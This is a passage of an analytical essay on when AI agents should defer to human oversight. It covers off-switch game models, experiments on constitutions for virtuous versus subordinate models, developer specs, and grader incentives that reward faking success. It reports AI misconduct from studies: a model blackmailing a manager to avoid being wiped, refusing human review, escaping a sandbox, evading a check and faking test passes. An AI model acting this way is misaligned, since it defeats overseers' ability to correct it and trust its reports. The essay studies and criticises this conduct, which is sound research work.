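This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4, the agent's own chance of being wrong if it acts. For any action that is more likely good than bad and could do as much harm as good, the agent should defer if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. An agent that is 95% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

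When mistakes do more harm than successes do good, an agent should defer even to people who err much more often. If a bad action is worth −100 instead of −10, the agent that is 95% sure should defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. But waiting can take up the human's time, which lowers the threshold. If that time is worth 2 to the human, the threshold in the original example drops from 0.4 to 0.2.

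Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car can determine what it should do and the toddler can't.

"The Off-Switch Game" models people as more likely to err when less is at stake. The chance that the human allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, she makes the wrong choice 12% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, and 45% of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. If the agent thinks the action has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being bad, it should defer to her when the values are +10 and −10, but decide for itself when they are +1 and −1. The assumption that people judge important actions more reliably seems optimistic. A programmer may judge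 small edits well and still misjudge a rare, complicated change to the payment system, where a mistake would be much worse.

The incentive to defer also fades as the agent becomes more certain of what the human wants. After years of working for one person, an agent might be 99% sure what she wants, and it would then ignore anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version of the problem in which the human first communicates her preferences. When she isn't fully rational, the agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. The switch can still be useful when the agent is certain of her preferences, because she may know facts about the situation that the agent doesn't.

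### When the agent is wrong about what people want

If the agent's beliefs are wrong, so is its calculation of whether to defer. Suppose it is 99% sure that the action is good when the true probability is 0.6, and the human errs 10% of the time. By its own estimate, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so it ignores the off switch and acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5, so this is the kind of mistake the off switch was meant to prevent.

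*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a worse case. In CIRL, the approach behind the off-switch game, an agent learns what a human values by interacting with her. Carey's system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which it is and advises the system. There is a 90% chance that the system works properly and follows good advice, and a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign. The faulty system values the −50 outcome at 54, so it gambles whatever the human says.

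The error and the bad gamble coincide 5% of the time. This lowers the expected value by 2.5, which is more than the system can gain in all the other cases combined, so the human would do better not to turn it on.

An off switch doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey it. A working system treats a shutdown command as evidence that continuing would be bad, but the faulty system already believes both outcomes of the gamble are good, so the command gives it no reason to stop. If engineers instead hard-code the system to shut down on command, the human can recommend the safe action and switch the system off if it gambles anyway. That policy is worth 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

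Hard-coding also fails if the faulty system can avoid the point where the human could press the switch. Carey considers two repairs. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even the working system shut down, so it produces nothing. The second is to compensate the system for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down. The system then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but not if it could gain something by avoiding it, for instance by using the switch's parts for something else.

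*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate over whether this kind of conditional deference is a strength or a flaw. It is a strength if the agent's beliefs are right, because disobeying orders then never leaves the human worse off on average. Defenders can also ask engineers to make the agent uncertain about more things, including its own programming. Carey replies that no agent can reason about every possible set of values, so engineers will have to use approximations, which may also contain mistakes.

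Carey's side of this argument is stronger, at least about emergencies. People need an off switch most when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the agent having the right beliefs. He would prefer a shutdown mechanism that relied on much less, such as one small module that engineers had verified. In ordinary work, uncertainty about human wishes is still a good reason for an agent to ask questions.

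### Training virtuous and subordinate models

The off-switch game assumes that engineers can choose what an agent wants and believes. With language models, they can only train for particular wants and beliefs and see what results. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on opposing ideals of deference and compared the results.

They wrote three constitutions, or lists of principles, each with ten articles. The virtuous constitution draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. It has the assistant judge every instruction rather than treat it as a command, and makes the assistant's own rational flourishing its ultimate good. The subordinate constitution draws on Aristotle's infamous account of the "natural slave" in the *Politics*. It has the assistant accept the user as the source of practical judgement, obey "lawful and reasoned commands" and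 leave ultimate ends for others to decide. A generic constitution asks for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Del Pinal and colleagues used a method called Constitutional AI. A model answered a prompt, then a model criticised the answer in light of a constitution and rewrote it, over three rounds. The researchers fine-tuned three base models, Mistral 7B, Qwen3.5 35B and Mistral Large (123 billion parameters), on a mix of the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones. For the two larger models, they also trained a "helpful-only" control without a constitution. For Qwen, they added a version whose constitution was a single sentence, such as "Be virtuous", picked at random from ten phrasings.

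Three tests measured what Del Pinal and colleagues call existential risk, meaning attitudes and behaviour that would endanger humanity if the system were vastly more capable. The first checked whether models would endorse each of 779 statements on topics such as power, oversight and self-improvement. In the second, another model played a colleague who spent up to ten turns pressing the agent to give up some access or authority, and a judge scored the agent's resistance from 1 to 10. In the third, the agent read office emails announcing a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it or to require human approval of its actions. Each model produced 2,400 responses, and the score was the share in which the agent acted against the decision.

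Two further tests measured general safety. One was HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. In the other, a company's expert warned in writing that a plan was illegal or dangerous, the leadership overruled the expert, and the agent was ordered to give final approval. The figures in the table are percentages, except for the resistance scores.

| Test | Base model | Helpful only | Virtuous | One sentence | Subordinate |
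|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky statements endorsed | Qwen | 49.8 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 29.1 |
| | Mistral Large | 60.3 | 51.1 | – | 35.6 |
| Resistance under pressure (1–10) | Qwen | 4.83 | 5.95 | – | 3.85 |
| Acted against a decision | Qwen | 54.3 | 51.2 | 43.7 | 29.3 |
| | Mistral Large | 51.6 | 42.5 | – | 20.2 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | Qwen | 11.1 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 15.4 |
| | Mistral Large | 35.0 | 14.0 | – | 20.7 |
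| Harmful plans approved | Qwen | 17.5 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 63.0 |
| | Mistral Large | 78.2 | 63.3 | – | 82.9 |

The subordinate models scored lower than the virtuous ones on every measure of existential risk and worse on every measure of general safety. The largest gap was in approving harmful plans. The subordinate Qwen model approved one such plan, an unlawful deduction from drivers' pay, 71% of the time, compared with 4% for the virtuous one.

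Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. After training that included questions about power and oversight, the virtuous version gave risky answers to 53.5% of the statements, the generic version to 37.1% and the subordinate version to 15.4%. The virtuous version fulfilled 9.6% of the harmful requests, the generic version 15.8% and the subordinate version 22.5%.

Del Pinal and colleagues also further trained a generic Mistral 7B model that had endorsed 32% of the risky statements. Virtuous training raised that to 53%, while subordinate training lowered it to 15%. But subordinate training also raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 4% to 22%, whereas virtuous training produced no clear trend.

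Virtuous training did not make the models reliably good. The virtuous Qwen model approved a drug launch in 48% of runs, although the chief medical officer had warned that about 3% of patients might have a serious reaction. In one of these runs, it called the decision an ethical dilemma in its private notes, then decided that its job was to carry out the plan. It authorised the shipment and sent the launch materials, without the safety analysis, to the company's team that deals with doctors.

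### Virtue or the wording of a constitution

The virtuous constitution openly prescribes independence. Under its articles, the assistant resists being shaped by reward signals or approval, and it doesn't accept shutdown as an act of humiliation. Some training examples go further. In one, a user asks whether the assistant would be happy for humans to monitor its every move, and in the rewritten answer the assistant declines because monitoring would undermine its "integrity and excellence". Unsurprisingly, models trained on such answers objected to oversight.

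Other Mistral 7B models were trained only on ordinary harmful requests, with no questions about power or oversight. The virtuous and generic versions of these models gave risky answers at similar rates. One judging method rated 48.8% of the virtuous model's answers and 44.2% of the generic model's as risky, and another rated 56.5% and 54.6% as risky. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

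The one-sentence constitution is a better test of virtue, because it left Qwen to supply its own idea of what virtue requires. That model acted against decisions in 43.7% of responses, compared with 51.2% under the full virtuous constitution, and approved harmful plans equally rarely. When the company introduced human approval of its actions, it objected 25% of the time instead of 36%. So some of the resistance came from the ten articles, and removing them had no measurable effect on general safety. (The judge's instructions for the two models differed slightly in a few of the scenarios, but not in those about human approval.)

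The results for the helpful-only controls are also evidence against the claim in the paper's title. On Mistral Large, the virtuous model was less likely than the control to endorse risky statements or act against decisions. On Qwen, the two endorsed risky statements about equally often, and the virtuous model acted against decisions slightly less often. Much of the gap between virtuous and subordinate models therefore comes from subordinate training, which removed resistance that was already there. The main exception is the conversation test, where the virtuous Qwen model resisted more than its control, especially when someone pressed it, without good arguments, to abandon a position.

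The scoring also makes ordinary disagreement look dangerous. The email test counted an agent as having "acted against the decision" whether it blackmailed an executive or politely asked the company to reconsider. A model's score for endorsing risky statements rose if it agreed that it wanted to be more creative, or if it disagreed that medical professionals usually know best about medicine.

Some of the resistance was unquestionably bad. In one run, the virtuous Qwen model learned that a manager was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair. It sent him an anonymous email threatening to expose the affair within 30 minutes unless he cancelled the wipe. It had been told to put business results above strict ethical constraints, but a virtuous agent would have ignored that instruction. The run is good evidence that this training can fail, but little evidence of what virtue requires.

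Del Pinal and colleagues also make a philosophical argument based on their reading of Aristotle. A rational agent, they argue, flourishes by pursuing its own projects with a sense of its own worth, so it should resist arbitrary interference. They accept that other kinds of flourishing may exist, but suspect these would amount to subordination.

The argument matters most if AI systems have a good of their own. If the standard for virtue is other people's good, as it is for Coleman and Okamoto, virtue doesn't require an AI system to put its own flourishing first. Even for humans, the argument gives no reason to resist interference that isn't arbitrary. A good junior surgeon lets a senior colleague stop an operation, and this doesn't make her servile. She knows she could be wrong without noticing, and that the hospital has not yet had time to find out how good she is.

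The experiments show that training for obedience can make a model much easier to misuse, but not that every way of making a model accept correction would have this effect. The subordinate constitution calls for deference to whoever is using the system, so it combines accepting correction with obeying orders. Del Pinal and colleagues did not test a constitution that called for accepting correction without obeying orders.

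### Intelligent disobedience

A guide dog is trained to disobey unsafe commands, such as an order to go forward when a car is coming. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that AI systems working with people should have the same ability, because strict obedience limits what they can contribute.

Mirsky describes five steps, from earlier work with Peter Stone. A guide robot starts with a standing objective, such as keeping its user safe. It works out what the user wants now, then how she plans to get it. Next it checks whether the plan is consistent with both objectives. If it isn't, the robot chooses a response, such as a question, an alternative plan or a refusal. Suppose the user asks for a left turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing she can't manage. A robot that understood the plan could suggest another route before the turn, while one that only checked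 each command would turn left and then refuse to cross.

The guide robot's refusal is consistent with the off-switch game. The user may know better than the robot where she wants to go, but the robot can see the car and she can't. A mistaken refusal also does little harm. If an unnecessary wait counts as a loss of 1 and a collision as a loss of 1,000, the robot should refuse to move whenever the chance of a collision is above about 0.1%.

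As a robot's autonomy increases, Mirsky's examples of disobedience become less like refusal. At a low level, a robot vacuum cleaner won't continue when a small animal is in its path. At a higher level, a machine temporarily takes control from a person. Higher still, a warehouse robot breaks through the fence around its working area to remove explosives during a fire. At the highest level, a system rejects its whole mission.

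If a vacuum cleaner stops when it shouldn't, the floor stays dirty and its owner can sweep it. If the warehouse robot is wrong about the fire, it has carried explosives out of the one place where people expected them to be. A system should be much surer that it is right before taking over than before refusing, because refusing still lets someone else decide what to do next.

One of Mirsky's examples, which seems wrong even at a low level, is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The user may be quoting a contract that contains the error, and changing the quotation could matter a great deal in court. The program has no better information about the document than she does, and it could have flagged the error again instead.

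Mirsky would let a system disobey its users, but its designers would keep ultimate control and set the thresholds at which it can disobey. For now, Mirsky says, researchers should study only cases in which the system and its human teammates share the same objectives. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit an ability to disobey. Someone who can persuade a system that an order is harmful might also persuade it that its own safeguards are harmful, so the ability needs a second layer of protection.

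These limits remove most of the apparent conflict with deference. They do not resolve the hardest case, in which a system with subtly wrong objectives disobeys at the wrong times for reasons it finds excellent.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic tries to combine independent judgement with deference. In *Claude's constitution* (2026), Anthropic's Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe the character they want the company's models to have. Del Pinal and colleagues quote the constitution's central aim, that Claude should be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", and think their findings apply to it.

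But the document limits Claude's judgement in a way that the virtuous constitution does not. During the current period of AI development, Claude is to prioritise not undermining legitimate human oversight, even over its wider ethical judgement. It may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, and say so, but it may not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or try to escape their control.

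The main reason, which also underlies Carey's objection, is that training is imperfect. A model could have bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it, and people can't yet reliably check for either. They need to be able to correct the model in both cases.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that accepting every correction means a loss of 2 if a model's values are sound, because some corrections will be mistakes, and that resisting correction means a loss of 100 if its values are seriously flawed. Accepting correction is then the better policy as long as the chance of seriously flawed values is above about 2%, and no developer can currently promise that it is lower. The model can't settle the matter by examining itself, because a model with flawed values might be just as sure that its values were sound.

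Anthropic also gives reasons against training models only to obey. A model that valued only conformity would have nothing else to guide it if it stopped conforming, and training for obedience might have unwanted effects on the rest of its character. The subordinate models that approved harmful plans fit the second concern quite well.

Anthropic acknowledges that under this policy a model won't resist oversight even in the rare case where resisting would be right. Anthropic is also not a neutral judge of the policy, since much of the oversight the policy protects is Anthropic's own. The argument from imperfect training doesn't depend on who makes it, but it supports oversight by outsiders just as well as oversight by the developer.

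### Refusing without resisting

Anthropic describes a position between servility and wilfulness. The agent can openly refuse a task, but it doesn't resist when people stop, inspect or change it. Refusal makes it harder to misuse, and accepting correction limits the harm if its judgement is bad. It is less clear that an agent can hold both dispositions without one undermining the other.

Openness alone doesn't make a refusal harmless. In one of Del Pinal and colleagues' conversations, the virtuous Qwen model decided which documents a law firm could withhold from the other side in a lawsuit. A partner announced that a human would have to approve each decision. The agent argued that spot checks already agreed with it 99.1% of the time. That was a fair point, but in a case with 412,000 documents, the remaining 0.9% is about 3,700. When the partner asked if it would comply, it said no, openly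 refusing human oversight.

An agent in the middle position therefore needs to treat the two kinds of request differently. It can refuse to send a false appeal or approve a dangerous drug. It can argue against a requirement that humans approve its work, but it has to cooperate if the firm imposes one. Some requests are of both kinds. If a company asks an agent to help train its own replacement, that is both a task and a way of correcting the agent. Refusing openly seems acceptable only if people can easily do the work without the agent.

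The agent's own reasons for refusing pose a more basic threat. Suppose it won't approve the drug because patients might die, and the company announces that it will replace the agent with one that will approve. An agent that cares only about the patients has the same reason to prevent its replacement as it had to refuse. If accepting correction is just one consideration among others, it will be outweighed whenever enough lives seem to be at stake, and a mistaken agent may often believe they are. The middle position is stable only if the agent treats non-resistance as a limit on what it may do for the patients, much as a doctor may feel bound not to deceive a patient even for the patient's own good.

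The limit has to cover indirect resistance too. Carey's faulty system obeys its off switch but avoids the place where anyone could press it. A language model could similarly avoid shutdown by talking people out of it. Stating an objection once, with reasons, gives the principal useful information, but continuing to argue after she has decided, or frightening her about the consequences, is a way of keeping control.

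Who gives the correction also matters. A criminal who steals the agent gains very little by switching it off, but by retraining it he could turn it into the servile agent he wants. An agent can therefore accept shutdown from more people than it accepts retraining from. There are exceptions, such as the toddler in the car, and a surgical robot should finish closing an artery before it stops. Designers should settle such exceptions in advance, because an agent that can decide for itself when stopping is unsafe has an excuse for never stopping.

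Experimental evidence on the middle position is thin but mildly encouraging. Independence and safety from misuse do not always trade off, since two models improved on both. The Qwen model with the one-sentence constitution acted against decisions in 44% of responses, compared with 54% for its helpful-only control, and approved harmful plans in 9% of runs, compared with 18%. The virtuous Mistral Large model also improved on both, though it still approved most of the harmful plans.

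None of these tests could have identified a model that held the position perfectly. Such a model would object to a bad decision, explain why, and then go along with being stopped or replaced, but the email test would count its objection as acting against the decision. A better test would record separately whether the model objected, whether it was honest, and whether it complied after being overruled.

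## How these dispositions are trained, specified and measured

A coding agent that has run out of ideas after an hour on a failing test can tell the programmer that it failed, or it can write a special case that makes the test pass and call this a repair. Its choice depends partly on what its developers rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If dishonesty scores better on average, developers can unintentionally train a dishonest agent.

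### What an honest report has to earn

Suppose finishing a task earns 1 and an honest report of failure earns 0. The grader catches a faked success with probability 0.2, and the agent then earns −1. Faking is worth

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

When the agent can't finish a task, training will therefore favour faking unless an honest report earns more than 0.6.

The developers could pay 0.7 for a report, but this also makes giving up more attractive. Let each further attempt cost 0.05 in computing and succeed with probability *p*. If the attempt fails, the agent can still report or fake, whichever earns more. Call the value of this fallback *f*. Another attempt is worth making when

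*p* × (1 − *f*) > 0.05

If the fallback were worth nothing, the agent would try again whenever its chance of success was above 5%.

| Chance of catching a fake | Reward for an honest report | Value of a fake | When the agent stops, it | It tries again if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | fakes | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | reports | 16.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | reports | 50% |
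| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | reports | 5.6% |

In the first row, the agent fakes success and also gives up honest work too early, because it can expect a good reward from faking. In the third row it is honest, but it quits tasks that it has a 45% chance of solving at the next attempt. Catching half of the fakes works much better than giving a large reward for reports, because a small reward is then enough to keep the agent honest and gives it little reason to quit.

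A larger penalty has a similar effect. If the grader still catches only 20% of fakes but each one it catches earns −4, faking earns 0 on average. But a larger penalty also reduces the average reward for honest work, because graders sometimes flag it by mistake. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of real successes, a real success earns 0.90 on average with a penalty of 1 and 0.75 with a penalty of 4.

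Developers might prefer to reward a report only when the task was impossible, which they can do by planting impossible tasks, like those in ImpossibleBench, in the training set. But an agent that thinks there is a 30% chance that the task is solvable expects a reward of only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 from a report, which is less than the 0.6 it expects from a fake. This scheme discourages early quitting but restores the incentive to cheat on tasks that are hard but possible.

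Training can also reduce the share of fakes the grader catches. Suppose half of the agent's fakes are crude and half are subtle, and the grader catches 36% of the crude ones and 4% of the subtle ones. It catches 20% overall, as before. But a crude fake earns 0.28 on average and a subtle one 0.92, so training favours the subtle ones. Once the agent produces only those, an honest report has to earn more than 0.92 to be the better option. Developers who measured the grader's accuracy only before training would greatly overestimate how well their incentives discourage faking.

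The same reasoning applies to other dispositions. If a grader checks only whether the test passes, an agent that takes the sales figures from the payroll folder scores as well as one that finds them in the project folder. If the grader rewards tidier code but ignores the time the programmer spends reviewing forty changed lines, training will tend to make the agent officious. The experiments on when to ask a question and when to make a new plan are encouraging, but each trained one disposition mostly in isolation. A reward for one disposition can easily interfere with another, as the table shows for honesty and persistence.

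### OpenAI's written rules

No set of graded tasks covers every situation, so AI developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document that ranks instructions by their source. Root-level rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's other instructions come next, then those of developers who build products on the models, then those of users.

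OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in a version since replaced, gave detailed instructions on authorised scope. Before a long task, the agent and the user had to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, and when it had to pause for clarification or approval. The agent could not leave this scope even if doing so seemed best for the user. If it could not finish within the scope, or if a wider scope would substantially improve the result, it had to ask.

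In OpenAI's example, a user asks an agent to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The agent first proposes a scope, with a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to complete the reservations, and waits for approval. It can then book flights and a hotel without asking about each one. Getting approval once at the start helps keep the user from growing tired of repeated requests.

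Every scope also had to include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stopped until someone confirmed a new scope. The timer limits obstinacy and fixation without relying on the agent's own estimate of its chances of success, but it could also interrupt an overnight database migration with half the records in each place. OpenAI therefore told models to prepare for sudden interruption by making backups, doing dry runs of irreversible steps, and documenting how to undo their changes.

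OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a form with fields for permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost, plus a space for other details. Ordinary software can enforce some of these limits, for example by blocking a purchase that exceeds the maximum cost. A limit such as not sending misleading emails still depends on the agent's judgement, because ordinary software can't determine whether an email is misleading.

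The 2025 version also barred models from adopting goals of their own, including self-preservation, accumulating resources and enforcing the law. They could consider these only as a means to following instructions. This rule alone would be a weak defence against the danger Bostrom describes, because his agent acquires resources purely as a means to its goal. A separate rule gave more protection by prohibiting hacking, deception and resource acquisition unless applicable instructions explicitly authorised them.

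The ban on enforcing the law covered whistleblowing, so it was stricter than Slavkovik and colleagues' proposal for authorised channels. OpenAI itself decided whether to report. It used automated monitoring to look for possible policy violations, and after human review it could refer a case to the police if the case involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

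Messages from tools, and text the agent found in files, had no authority by default. Under this rule, the agent could learn of a security problem from a comment in a program, but the comment couldn't change the agent's instructions. An encouraging "GO" from another agent normally wouldn't authorise anything either.

These rules restrained excessive drive more firmly than they corrected a lack of it. OpenAI did warn against trivial questions, and against scopes so narrow that users would approve everything out of habit. But it left the agent to judge which questions are trivial, how much improvement is "substantial" and whether an action is proportionate to its objective. An agent that finds a second bug, for example, still has to judge whether the programmer wants to hear about it.

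### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

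OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regrets the change but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. That seems right for effects on the user herself. For example, a programmer can sensibly let an agent delete her own files without a backup. But the old rule also required models to disrupt other people as little as possible, and she has no right to waive that on behalf of colleagues waiting for the test server. Those colleagues now have to rely more on the general rules against harm.

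According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision also gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. For example, when someone is comparing job offers, the model can consider priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them.

Other additions deal with deference. Models should actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and flag any disagreement with a decision. They also mustn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to another agent or by getting the same result indirectly. That last rule would cover the model that disguised a login credential to get past an automatic check.

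OpenAI also specifies how an agent may use its predictions about people. The agent can point out that a user may come to regret an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if she has already made the decision it predicts. This matters for the authorisation standard, because an agent can only predict what its principals would endorse. Under this rule, a prediction that the charity's director would approve an appeal may be a good reason to show it to her, but it doesn't count as her approval.

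OpenAI's rule for requests that conflict with a user's earlier commitment is illustrated with an example about cake. A user tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, then asks for a lava cake. The model should check with her first, then order the cake if she says she wants it despite her earlier instruction. Thezvi would let users make such commitments harder to reverse. That would help some people keep their resolutions, but an agent that enforces a user's old instructions over her new ones is harder to correct when the old ones were a mistake. OpenAI's rule is the safer default, and a user who wants more resistance could ask for a delay before the order goes through.

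In another example, the user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby for under $20. The model has access to an old order in which she mentioned a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants it to choose a restaurant but ask, before ordering, whether to add a note about the allergy. Ordering without mentioning the allergy would ignore the danger, while adding the note without asking would share her medical information without her consent. Answering the question takes her a few seconds, so Horvitz's calculation also supports asking.

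Thezvi complains that many of the new examples have several sufficient reasons pointing the same way, so they don't teach a model what to do when the reasons conflict. This is a serious criticism of any attempt to specify a mean between two extremes by example, because models need little help with cases far from the threshold and will make most of their mistakes near it.

Specifying a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised document. The company is exploring new training methods to help models internalise the principles.

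### The autonomy people grant

Developers and users can also limit an agent from outside, however it was trained. Engineers have long ranked machines by how much control a person keeps. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the car industry has levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role.

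| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs everything and the agent acts on command |
| 2 | Collaborator | They plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but consults the user about expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only after a failure, at a high-risk point or when it needs approval |
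| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, while the user can read its logs and press an emergency off switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

An autonomy level describes what people let an agent do, not how much drive it has, so an agent can have too little or too much drive for its level. The research agent that stopped after 65 seconds, with nobody to tell it to continue, had plenty of autonomy and very little drive. The model that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox had too much drive for the autonomy OpenAI had granted it.

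Capability is distinct from drive. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, reports Feng and colleagues' view that evaluators should test capability and also measure how much user involvement an agent requests. Evaluators would need to hold permissions fixed to use this as a measure of drive, because an agent that asks ten questions a day might be timid, or its owner might have told it to ask before every purchase.

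Running the same agent at several levels would be more informative. A well-adjusted agent should consult the user often at level 3 and much less at level 4. An agent that asks equally often at both is ignoring its permissions, even if that rate suits one of the levels.

Figures on everyday use also need care, because they can't show on their own how much a model has changed. If a company's customers let their agents work for 40 minutes between messages, up from 20 a year ago, the customers may trust the agents more or be giving them longer jobs, or the new model may be more persistent or merely slower. The company could measure the change in the model by giving the old and new models the same tasks and permissions.

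Approvals can also give a false impression of control. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep users at level 4 from losing interest and approving requests without thinking. For example, a programmer's agent might take 100 actions a day, two of which are harmful mistakes. If it asks about all 100 and she reads only 20% of the requests, she will catch 0.4 mistakes a day on average. If it asks about the ten riskiest and she reads 90% of those requests, she will catch 1.8, provided both mistakes are among the ten. Even if only one is, she will catch 0.9, more than twice as many as when it asks about all 100.

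That second arrangement depends on the agent, or some other program, recognising which actions are risky, so at level 4 the user's control is only as good as the system's judgement about when to involve her. Permissions that software enforces, such as a maximum cost or a locked folder, don't depend on that judgement.

### Does training produce a disposition?

An agent that stopped at every sandbox restriction during training may have learned a disposition to respect restrictions. It may instead have learned only to stop when it sees that sandbox's error message, which is too narrow to be much use. The two would look the same until the agent met a different kind of restriction.

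In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how far a trained character extends beyond the examples that taught it. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples could make it behave badly in many other ways. One explanation is that models learn to imitate many characters from the text they first train on, and later training mostly selects and refines one of them. If so, training on a narrow set of good examples should also make a model behave well in other ways.

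The experiment used Mistral 7B, a small open model that had been trained to be helpful but not safe. The researchers wrote four constitutions. One was based on consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and one on Kantian duty. The other two described a virtuous agent and a subordinate agent. They again used Constitutional AI, with a larger model rewriting the answers.

They trained four "broad" models, one for each constitution, on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safety examples on topics from weapons to misinformation. They then trained eight "narrow" models, whose 500 safety examples were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. To make the test fair, they removed examples that also belonged to another category, so the harassment set, for instance, contained nothing about weapons.

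All the constitutions produced what the paper calls emergent alignment. The narrow models were significantly safer than the original model on HarmBench, including on categories missing from their training. The models also tended to endorse statements that fitted their constitution. For example, one trained on consequentialist answers about a single kind of harm agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with beliefs about duty.

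But the constitutions that produced the safest broad models did not always produce the safest narrow ones. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should separately measure how well a character carries over to unfamiliar cases, which they call its projectability. This matters in practice for agents because they constantly meet situations that weren't in their training.

A habit of refusing anything that sounds harmful could explain the narrow models' HarmBench results, but it doesn't explain why different constitutions led to different beliefs. Those beliefs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the rewritten answers may have taught each model to talk like its constitution, and a model that agrees it should defer to experts may not do so in practice. The experiment also used a small model and no long tasks, so it doesn't settle whether training an agent to respect one boundary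 makes it respect others.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, doubts that such models have character. Zare defines character as a stable, integrated organisation of emotional dispositions and thinks it requires three things that current language models lack: a body or something like it that the system must regulate, which gives the system stakes of its own; continuity over time, so that one episode affects the next; and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values.

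Researchers found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented emotions, and altering these patterns changed how often the model cheated on tasks, blackmailed people or flattered them. Zare accepts this as strong evidence that the patterns cause some of the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that the model feels anything, or that the patterns direct attention, memory and readiness to act as fully as emotions do.

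The lack of continuity is a good reason to deny that a model has a life story, but it doesn't rule out functional dispositions. Someone who can't form new memories may still be patient every day. Similarly, a model starts each job afresh but with the same trained network, which can make its behaviour stable. The first condition matters even less for agentive virtues, since their value doesn't depend on the agent having a good of its own.

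Zare is more persuasive about evidence. An evaluator's approval of a model's answers may show only that the model complies under favorable conditions. A stable disposition should survive unfamiliar situations, deliberate disturbance and changed incentives. To test whether an agent is honest about failure, researchers could tell it that the company will replace it unless 95% of its tests pass. If it starts faking results, its earlier honesty depended on there being no penalty for failure.

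Zare also argues that practical wisdom includes working out which features of a situation matter, as well as responding well to someone else's description of it. Written dilemmas mainly test the response, because the writer has already picked out the relevant facts. This may be one reason GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in written dilemmas but cheated in most of its runs on impossible tasks.

A system could meet all of Zare's conditions and still not be good. Zare points out that a fully integrated character could be organised around indefensible ends, so an agent that commits fraud could pass every test of stability.

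### Scoring both extremes

A single score for drive can't show whether an agent's mistakes are mostly timid or mostly reckless. Suppose two agents are each right on 79% of a set of test tasks, half of which call for stopping. Agent A acts on 98% of the tasks where it should act but stops on only 60% of those where it should stop. Agent B acts when it should 60% of the time and stops when it should 98% of the time. If an unwanted action does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop, Agent A's mistakes do about ten times as much harm in total as Agent B's.

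| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Acts when it should | 98% | 60% |
| Stops when it should | 60% | 98% |
| Loss per 100 test tasks, 50 of which call for stopping | 2,005 | 200 |
| Loss per 100 everyday tasks, 2 of which call for stopping | 90 | 200 |

Agent A does ten times as much damage as Agent B on the test but less than half as much in everyday use, because occasions for stopping are rare and Agent B keeps interrupting ordinary work. If the damage from an unwanted action were above about 245, as it might be if the agent had access to a bank account, Agent B would be the better choice in everyday use too. A buyer therefore needs both scores and a rough idea of how often the job calls for stopping and how much damage each mistake would do.

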